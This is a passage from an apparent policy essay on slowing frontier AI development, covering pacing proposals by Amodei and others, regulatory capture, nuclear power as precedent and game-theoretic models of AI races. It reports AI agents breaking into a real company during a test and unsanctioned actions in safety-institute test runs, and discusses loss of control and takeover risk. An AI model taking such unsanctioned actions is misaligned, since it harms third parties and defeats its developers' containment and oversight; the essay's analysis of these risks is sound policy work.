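Narayanan and Kapoor still support some regulation, including disclosure rules for developers of high-stakes systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and safety rules where markets give companies too little reason to be careful. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they describe voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

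They resist "extraordinary" intervention. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would act on predicted harm. But it would go through normal lawmaking if Congress passed it, and a company is directly responsible for damage its own agents cause.

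Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments can find a compromise between their outlook and that of people who fear superintelligence. Central control might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power, and spreading that power through open models might make a superintelligence impossible to control. This is a serious challenge to any middle course, but pacing does not have to reduce the number of people who have AI. A rule that delays every frontier developer equally leaves existing models as widely available as before. Within a pacing plan, their objection would apply to licences and bans on open models.

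Resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, which its advocates admit is a practical weakness. The US federal government has yet to act even on disclosure and auditing, where both camps agree. Hospitals, schools and power grids remain poorly defended, and until that changes, the argument that society can protect itself without restricting AI is weaker.

### Slow adoption and fast research

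Slow adoption outside AI laboratories does not slow research inside them. A laboratory can invent a method, build a coding tool with it and give the tool to its own engineers without persuading any customers to use it. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, raises related objections to the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress.

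In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker. METR estimated that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #194* that many people shortened their forecasts in response, and that some of them had gone too far.

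However, an August essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* reports two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. This is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can greatly speed up research while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Faster research alone would leave regulators less time.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor considered the pace of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant" to AI's effects, because they thought benefits and risks came mainly from deployment. They expected automation of AI research to increase gradually. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. Advocates of pacing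 want a way to slow AI development in place before anyone knows whether he is right.

Attackers do not have to wait for slow adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May. A criminal can use a new tool the day it appears, so gradual adoption is a better reason for calm about jobs than about cyberattacks.

They also argued that a system which followed orders too literally would fail in minor settings before anyone trusted it with important ones. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents did fail during a test, but in doing so they broke into a real company, so developers can no longer treat testing as a harmless stage before use. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded similar behaviour in late July, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Freedom Bunker.

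In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) kept their framework that September and presented it as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They note that people in AI safety have largely treated these incidents as a crisis of alignment that will worsen as agents learn to reason covertly. Their older essay suggests another reading, that the break-in was a failure of containment and calls for tighter limits on what agents can reach. Such limits are sensible whatever one thinks about alignment, but a laboratory has to set them before running the test, and outsiders have little power to make it do so.

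### Liability and customers

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, says the leading laboratories can slow down without anyone's permission and that liability already makes misalignment expensive. According to Sinha, two chief executives added that customers abandon misaligned agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars offers some support, since the cautious company Waymo overtook the more aggressive Cruise. But Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence.

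Sinha answers in The New Indian Express that OpenAI's agents attacked third parties, and that customers' choices would not reflect those parties' losses. Liability can cover such losses, but only after the damage is done, and no company could compensate the world for a catastrophe. Victims also need to know what happened. Fortune (2026) observed that the public learned of the break-in only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. No policy then in place for frontier risks would have required them to tell even the government. For liability to work as Sacks hopes, the law would at least have to require companies to report such incidents.

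### Regulatory capture

Companies can't easily turn a duty to report to their own advantage, but other rules may be easier to exploit. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of this danger. Governments can grant subsidies, control prices and keep competitors out. Each firm in an industry may gain a great deal from such favours, while each member of the public loses very little, so the industry organises and the public does not. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it most.

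Critics made the same charge against the large laboratories in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told them to police themselves without a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules aimed at firms with many lawyers would let those firms write the rules and shut others out. Sinha adds that requiring a certificate for every model with a certain ability would freeze the ranking of companies when the rule takes effect.

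Critics can point to Anthropic's own conduct. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that a bill the company had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and that it was weaker than the similar FRONTIER Act. Before Amodei presented the delay to Anthropic's next model as part of pacing, the company had described it in its stock market listing papers as protection against theft. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises essays by company leaders, including one Amodei wrote in 2024, for acknowledging risks in a way that makes the leaders' own firms seem indispensable, while omitting competitors and revenue.

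Other events fit the theory less neatly. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which is hard to explain if the company had captured the government. One of the industry's clearest successes that year was blocking a planned self-regulatory body. Sinha writes that the plan collapsed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned the president and argued that it would entrench the top three laboratories. Firms strong enough to write rules can also be strong enough to block them, so the absence of rules doesn't prove that the public interest prevailed.

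Compulsory audits burden small companies more than large ones, while a waiting period for models that advance the frontier burdens the leader most and leaves small companies unaffected. A laboratory that had fallen behind might be tempted to support a waiting period, since it would benefit from making the leader wait. One critic accused Anthropic of wanting to do this.

Evaluators' independence is a separate problem. Sinha notes that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas AI companies invite and contract their embedded evaluators. Sacks points out that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. These concerns are good reasons to have a public body choose and pay the evaluators, but they are weak grounds for doing without evaluation.

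### Who controls the brake

A public body could abuse its power even if no company had captured it. Le Pogam complains that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Those officials could favour a friendly company, punish a critical one or keep the strongest models for the state.

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier give this fear a theoretical basis in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They build on *The Narrow Corridor*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where state and society are both strong enough to restrain each other. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) traces how the strength of state and society changed in different countries. Britain stays inside the corridor as both grow stronger together. China after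 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave it as the state becomes dominant, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with both weak.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that very capable AI could threaten a free society by making the state either too powerful or too weak. A government could use it to watch everyone and to replace officials who might refuse an order. Or private groups could become so powerful that the state could no longer govern them. Opponents of all special controls can use the warning about government power, but not the whole argument, because Bullock, Hammond and Krier also propose technical safeguards, human oversight and adaptable regulation.

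The concentration-of-power objection also applies to companies that nobody can stop. Burg and Jekielek report Kokotajlo's warning that if a company did manage to control a superintelligence, a tiny group would hold more power than any group in history. Without a regulator able to stop the company, that power would stay with unelected executives. The objection is therefore a strong reason to limit what a regulator can do, but a much weaker reason to have no regulator. Published tests, appeals to a court and a bar on exempting favoured companies would all help limit the regulator's power.

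### Nuclear power as a warning

A regulator given limited powers may gain more over time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demands for state control to keep growing unless supporters of restrictions specify where they would stop. But one of their own examples shows that controls can be reversed. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and sought access to private communications. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

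American nuclear power is a more troubling precedent, because the industry stopped growing even though the federal government never banned new reactors. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 alone. They later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for roughly three decades after 1978. Costs had risen steeply. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost about three times their original estimates on average, before interest. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost.

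The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed regulation for most of this. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he estimated that increasingly strict rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, even without counting inflation. Requirements often changed during construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest for longer before the plant earned any revenue.

Later research attributes less of the increase in nuclear construction costs to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) traced more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour, though safety rules may have led to some of that supervision. It also found that safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. Costs fell over time in South Korea, where the industry repeated standard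 designs, according to *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016).

Slower growth in demand also contributed to the decline. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis but grew much more slowly afterwards, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the industry's position worse, but orders had already collapsed.

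Regulation probably made American reactors considerably more expensive, but it does not explain the collapse by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the public backlash over safety, which they say badly damaged nuclear power's prospects in many countries. If they are right, people who want AI to spread have their own reason to prevent a serious accident.

AI companies also differ from utilities in the 1970s because demand for their products is growing and they can adapt software faster than a builder can alter a half-finished reactor. The lesson that carries over best is that open-ended requirements do damage. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days but would let an agency extend it. If the law set no limit on extensions, the agency could turn a short delay into a halt without a vote in Congress.

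## The case for slowing down without stopping

People who want AI development to continue, but more slowly, start from a dilemma. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compared it in 2022 to a race through a minefield where any single mine could be big enough to kill all the racers. A developer that moves too fast may cause a catastrophe with a system it cannot control, but if it moves too slowly, a less careful rival may cause one instead.

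Karnofsky hoped that cautious developers would together stay strong enough to contain the incautious ones, by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by preventing the damage. This gives careful people a reason to keep building, because if they all withdrew, the people who worried least would have the strongest systems. He did not expect the market alone to produce enough caution, since making a system safe enough to sell takes much less work than ruling out a rare catastrophe. He also recognised that every company would tend to think its own systems were the safe ones.

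### Coordinated pausing

Companies that would all prefer to go slowly might make a deal to do so. In 2023 two researchers at GovAI worked out how one could operate. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses the development and release of similar models, and publishes no related research.
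3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and adds safety measures.
5. Companies resume the paused work only after meeting set safety thresholds.

Unlike the six-month pause that campaigners had requested earlier that year, this scheme starts a pause only when a test finds something dangerous. Until then companies work at full speed, and afterwards they stop only the related work. Alaga and Schuett did not define how dangerous a result must be, or how similar two models must be for both to stop. They wanted a high threshold, because a pause is a severe measure, but a high threshold is more likely to miss dangerous models, which they also wanted to avoid. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but that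 wording does not settle where the threshold should be.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a single auditor who tests several companies' models, or law. Alaga and Schuett thought competition law was a serious obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Using a single auditor might reduce that problem. Only a law would bind a company that did not want to take part.

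The large laboratories adopted a looser approach, the "if-then commitments" described in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks of this kind. But each company chose its own thresholds, usually with little explanation, and a dangerous result at one company did not oblige the others to stop.

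### Amodei's three steps

Amodei came late to the idea of slowing AI development. In January 2026 he still thought slowing AI down was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). In June he called for compulsory testing and for government power to stop dangerous models (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). By September he wanted the companies themselves to slow down, because AI was now speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, but he gave no calculation to support this.

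His September plan has three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company admits outside assessors, who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
- Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

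A company can admit evaluators on its own, but coordination between companies needs government support, partly because of the competition law problem that Alaga and Schuett described.

For the global step, Amodei wants China's cooperation, but he also wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He argues that a large lead gives democracies room to slow down without being overtaken. The two goals are in tension because Chinese officials could reasonably see the policy as an attempt to keep China behind. Amodei also raised the possibility of a worldwide pause, but thought governments were unlikely to agree on one.

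### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei turned from what companies might agree to what Congress should require. He would apply the law to frontier companies and leave smaller ones out, according to the Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI. His five principles are:

- Risk assessment. Companies assess the risks when they begin training a frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents.
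- Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Officials can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators. The access that Anthropic offered voluntarily in September becomes compulsory for all frontier companies.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A much more capable new model must wait before it can help develop its successors.
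- Pacing the frontier. Officials can stop a company from training or deploying a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Power over training and internal use matters most for controlling the pace of AI development, because rules that apply only at release don't cover the models that companies use in private.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the new rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points. He is less confident about the assessments and audits, because a company could write a report that met the law's wording but revealed little. He thinks the proposals still need a way to make companies act on the findings of a report or test.

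### Capability thresholds without compute caps

MIRI's treaty would limit the computation used in training, while Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do. To apply such limits, an agency would have to choose the dangerous abilities, a test for each, and the safeguards a company needs before its model reaches a given score. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the dangerous ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard is making sure that customers cannot easily get the model to do this.

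Unlike MIRI's caps, thresholds of this kind do not become outdated as training methods improve. They also do not restrict large training runs that are harmless. But they are harder to apply in advance. An inspector can calculate the size of a run before it starts, but a model's abilities appear only during or after training, so the company would need to test the model repeatedly while training it and have the safeguards ready beforehand.

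Karnofsky suggests preparing the hardest relevant test that is feasible. Testers might ask a model to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Such a test is expensive, but testers can run cheaper ones first, because a model that fails those would very probably fail the hard one too.

Amodei would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, and suggests CAISSI, a federal body that tests AI models, but he gives no values for them. An agency would need legal powers and staff to do this. Hatheway noted in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (May 2026) that the federal government's testing centre still relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models worked for the companies that build them.

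Other advocates of pacing would regulate how companies divide their computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a rule under which a company must use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of its safety research, so if it disguised capabilities work as safety work, its competitors could use the results too. An auditor could check these shares without judging how dangerous a model is. But the group found that most of the delay from a constant share would come while models are still fairly weak, although delay is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research.

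The Institute for Progress, a research organisation in Washington, combines the two approaches. Its paper *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research. If a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

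### How the waiting period would work

Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply only to much more capable new models, and would only stop a company from using them to work on future frontier models. The company could still use them for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Without the rule, each new model would start speeding up work on its successor before people had studied the new model.

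As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose four successive models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days to build, because each does research twice as fast as the one before. Suppose also that the company must wait 75 days before starting each one.

| Model | Days to build | Finished without waiting | Finished with a 75-day wait each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | Day 120 | Day 195 |
| Second | 60 | Day 180 | Day 330 |
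| Third | 30 | Day 210 | Day 435 |
| Fourth | 15 | Day 225 | Day 525 |

The four 75-day waits add 300 days to the original 225, for a total of 525. Each wait is longer relative to building time as development speeds up. The first model takes 195 days instead of 120, while the fourth takes 90 instead of 15. Without waits, the building times in this example would never total more than 240 days, however many models followed.

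The delay would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models during each wait. Suppose AI does all the research, and the company starts work on each new model immediately, using the best older model it is allowed to use and switching to a faster one as soon as that model's wait ends. It would finish the fourth model after about 353 days, so the rule would delay that model by 128 days instead of 300. The waiting period would slow the acceleration without stopping it, since the gaps between models would keep shrinking, and the last gap would be about 38 days, half the length of the waiting period.

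The rule also limits how often a stronger model can join the research, but not how much stronger each model may be. A company might attempt bigger jumps to wait less often, or advance in small steps and argue that no single model was "much more capable" than the last. An agency would need a capability threshold to deal with either tactic, which is a good reason to adopt both measures.

The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version, in which companies may do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier. Like Amodei's rule, it would have the greatest effect if AI were improving itself quickly. Someone who doubts that AI will do so would lose little by supporting the rule, since on that view an older model is nearly as useful as a new one.

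Both versions require an auditor to decide what a model is working on. Amodei's exemption for safety work makes this harder, because much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project would like a similar exemption but would drop it if it proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

### Altman and Brockman's evolving limits

Amodei's speed limit concerns how fast AI improves. In OpenAI's post of the same day, Altman and Brockman focus more on how far ahead of people it gets. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which developers could relax as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds.

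For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, how well people can follow what a model is doing. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

Amodei's plan would let a company proceed once its safeguards matched its model's abilities, but Altman and Brockman would hold back even a perfectly aligned model if it were too far beyond human understanding. Such a limit needs a definition of "smart" that covers many abilities because, as Fist and colleagues point out, AI is already superhuman at some of them, including many aspects of programming.

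Altman and Brockman do not suggest where the first limit should be, who would set it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. They leave society to decide how far AI should surpass people, but they don't propose a way to decide or give government a particular role. They say the companies need common standards because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind its competitors. But if no one enforces the standards, a competitor could still refuse to adopt them and get ahead of those that did. According to NDTV Profit, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

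### Testing, blocking and staged access

Pacing also covers how companies release finished models. Mowshowitz notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release, so the dispute is mainly about what should happen when a model does badly. In May 2026 the White House was considering a review by intelligence and security officials that would not necessarily have held a model back. Hatheway argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

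A government's power to block AI models can be narrow or broad. Anthropic's leaked October bill would have let the government stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The danger would have had to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could have sought a block, and it would have had to persuade a federal court in Washington.

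Amodei's November principles would let officials act against any unacceptable risk through a defined administrative procedure, and would also cover training and internal use. The court in the October draft would better protect companies against an official with a grudge. The November version is more useful for pacing, because a government that must wait until harm is imminent cannot slow anything down in advance.

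Staged access gives officials an option between banning a model and releasing it to everyone. A developer first gives the model to a small group, such as security specialists who can repair the weaknesses it finds. Access then expands to selected customers and later to the general public, with the developer checking for misuse before each expansion. Companies have held models back over the risk of misuse before. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early model, because it feared the model would be used to produce fake news and spam. Scientific American reported that Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly in spring 2026, saying the model was too good at finding software flaws.

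Staged release works only if the developer can withdraw access, which is why Alaga and Schuett wanted participants in their scheme to keep frontier models unpublished. It also does not protect against accidents inside a company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and no limit on public access would have prevented that.

### Critics who want development to stop

Some critics share Amodei's fears but think his remedy is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).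 The calculation with older models supports Yoon, at least for a 75-day wait with no other restriction. But Amodei's plan would also let an agency lengthen the wait or block a model at a threshold. Whether those powers would be enough depends on numbers he has not proposed.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make a more basic objection. Like MIRI, they doubt that anyone can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so they expect judging models one at a time to fail. Companies would then continue as before, but with official approval. The AI Futures Project had earlier called limits based on outside risk assessments its best guess at an ideal system, though it warned that governments might implement them badly.

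Slowing down could still leave a lot of danger. In the organisation's example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development continued at full speed, and at about 40% under risk limits that kept the United States ahead of China. Each of three companies would run a risk of roughly 1% a month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

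Anyone who accepts those estimates has a strong reason to prefer a halt, if one is achievable. Someone who thinks the original danger is a few per cent might reasonably accept a slowdown that cuts it by half. Amodei appears to be in the second group. He believes developers can make the risks very small and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. The answer would show whether Amodei disagrees with advocates of a halt mainly about what governments can achieve or about the danger itself.

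### Critics who fear a first step to a stop

Opponents of regulation worry that a slowdown would lead to broader controls. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that Amodei was OpenAI's research director when the company withheld GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive and did no great harm. The article argues that officials should not treat each stronger model as an automatic excuse for more control.

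The GPT-2 episode is a good reason to be wary of restricting software because of a prediction. But the delay did little harm, and in 2026 advocates of slowing down can point to an actual attack by AI agents. The worry that a regulator's powers would grow has more support. The AI Futures Project's own list of options begins with a temporary pause, and an agency could keep extending Amodei's waiting period unless Congress capped the extensions. An expiry date for the law would also help limit the agency's powers.

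Fist and colleagues set similar conditions for any intervention. It should apply only to work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, let existing AI continue to spread, and avoid creating an agency that others could easily misuse. Even then, they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

### Anthropic's motives

Critics on the right and the left suspect that the proposals serve Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, goes further than Sacks's complaint about METR and claims that evaluators with ties to Anthropic would control the whole industry. When Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, sceptics read its warnings as a business strategy. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher after Amodei announced his principles and the delay to the company's next model,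 according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not expect pacing to ruin the company, though a single day's trading is weak evidence of anything more.

The October bill is better evidence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted contained none of the strong ones. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that some of the ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. He promised to revise the section on state laws, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

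Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. This test would show a good deal about the company but less about the proposals, because a waiting period would slow an intelligence explosion by the same amount regardless of why it was proposed.

### Slowing down in order to go faster

Some AI enthusiasts also favour pacing. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a saying from military training: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." On this view, a developer that proceeds carefully reaches its goal sooner than one that rushes and has to recover from its mistakes.

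Part of the case for slowing down is political. Fist and colleagues fear that disruption from AI could provoke badly designed restrictions, such as broad bans on new data centres. If a delay of a few months prevented an accident that would have led to such a ban, companies would gain more than they lost. Pacing could also directly speed up the use of AI if companies moved computing power from training new models to serving customers.

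The argument fails if the delay doesn't prevent an accident, or if officials keep extending it. It also applies better to the industry as a whole than to any one company. A company that slows down alone loses sales and falls behind, while its competitors also benefit when it avoids an accident and can still cause one themselves.

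## Whether rivals can hold back together

If all AI companies slowed down together, none would fall behind, but each might be tempted to cheat. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which facts a decision to cheat would depend on, but it cannot predict whether Anthropic or China would cheat.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

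In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because it wins if the rival pauses and avoids falling behind if the rival races. Both sides therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. Trust does not help, because a side gains by racing even when it is certain the other will pause. Both will hold back only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

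In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if it is sure the other will, and to race if it expects the other to race. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. A joint race is stable in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, but a joint pause is stable only in a trust dilemma. Which of the two occurs in a trust dilemma depends on what each side expects the other to do.

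In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, because any laboratory or country that slowed alone risked defeat. But slowing alone is a losing move in a trust dilemma too. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma only if each would still want to race when it was sure its rivals would hold back.

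### A worked example

This simplified example uses invented numbers. Two equally capable rivals each want to build superintelligence first. A safe win is worth 1 to either rival, and coming second safely is worth 0. If both pause to work on safety, each later has an even chance of a safe win, so each expects 0.5. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. Each side that races adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe, which is worth −C to both sides, whichever side caused it.

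One side can then expect the following:

- If both pause, it gets 0.5.
- If it races alone, it gets 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C, or 0.765 − 0.15C.
- If it pauses while its rival races, it gets 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15C, or 0.085 − 0.15C.
- If both race, they avoid catastrophe with a probability of 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225. It gets 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775C, or about 0.361 − 0.2775C.

Racing is better against a rival that pauses if C is below about 1.77 (where 0.765 − 0.15C > 0.5), and against a rival that races if C is below about 2.17 (where 0.361 − 0.2775C > 0.085 − 0.15C).

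| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Races alone | Pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.615 | −0.065 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.465 | −0.215 | −0.194 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.315 | −0.365 | −0.471 |

When C is below 1.77, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 1, both race and each expects 0.084 instead of the 0.5 they could have had by both pausing. Between 1.77 and 2.17 they are in a trust dilemma, where both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. Above 2.17 each side does better by pausing whatever the other does, so both pause without an agreement.

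In the trust dilemma, how confident a side needs to be that its rival will pause depends on C. When C is 2, a side should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to do the same. When C is 1.8, it needs to be about 90% sure.

These values of C are lower than they may look. A side with a C of 2 would accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for a two-in-three chance of a safe win, if it would otherwise be certain to come second. Few people who expect a catastrophe to mean extinction would take that gamble. But the boundaries also depend on how likely a catastrophe is. If each racer adds a 5% chance instead of 15%, they rise to about 7.1 and 7.5, and many more combinations of hopes and fears lead to a race.

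A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives a simpler rule by assuming that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. Let W be the value of winning and D the harm of a catastrophe. The race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who claimed that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. By this rule, Ash would be right only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good. The rule omits the harm of losing because a side that is certain its rival will pause does not fear losing.

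### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much later work builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team chooses how careful to be. A team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's precautions then determine the chance of disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team succeeding safely. At maximum enmity, a team considers another's safe success as bad as a disaster.

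The table applies their formulas to a case with maximum enmity, where capability varies over a range twice as wide as the full range of safety precautions.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. Cutting precautions improves a team's chance of winning, but the added danger matters only if that team wins. With five equal teams instead of two, each is less likely to win and so worries less about the risk it adds.

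Knowing a rival's progress can also raise the risk. When every team's capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, and if the runner-up is close behind, the leader abandons almost all precautions. A team that knows no one's capability, not even its own, can't tell when the race is close, so it chooses a moderate level of safety.

Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. If capability matters little and enmity is low, teams may be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. And if teams know only their own capability and it matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The model lets each team choose its precautions only once, so it leaves out one of the main uses of information, which is to let a team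 respond when a rival speeds up.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when two self-interested countries would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been through peer review. The model has four parameters:

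- The capability gap is how far the leading country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where it makes no difference who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is C, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure countries are that the better-placed one will win, or that anyone can build superintelligence at all.

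In the paper's model, a country that pauses has a safety level of 100% and one that races has 85%, so there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing country wins. Surveys of AI researchers informed this figure, but they differ widely, and the paper acknowledges that they are very uncertain.

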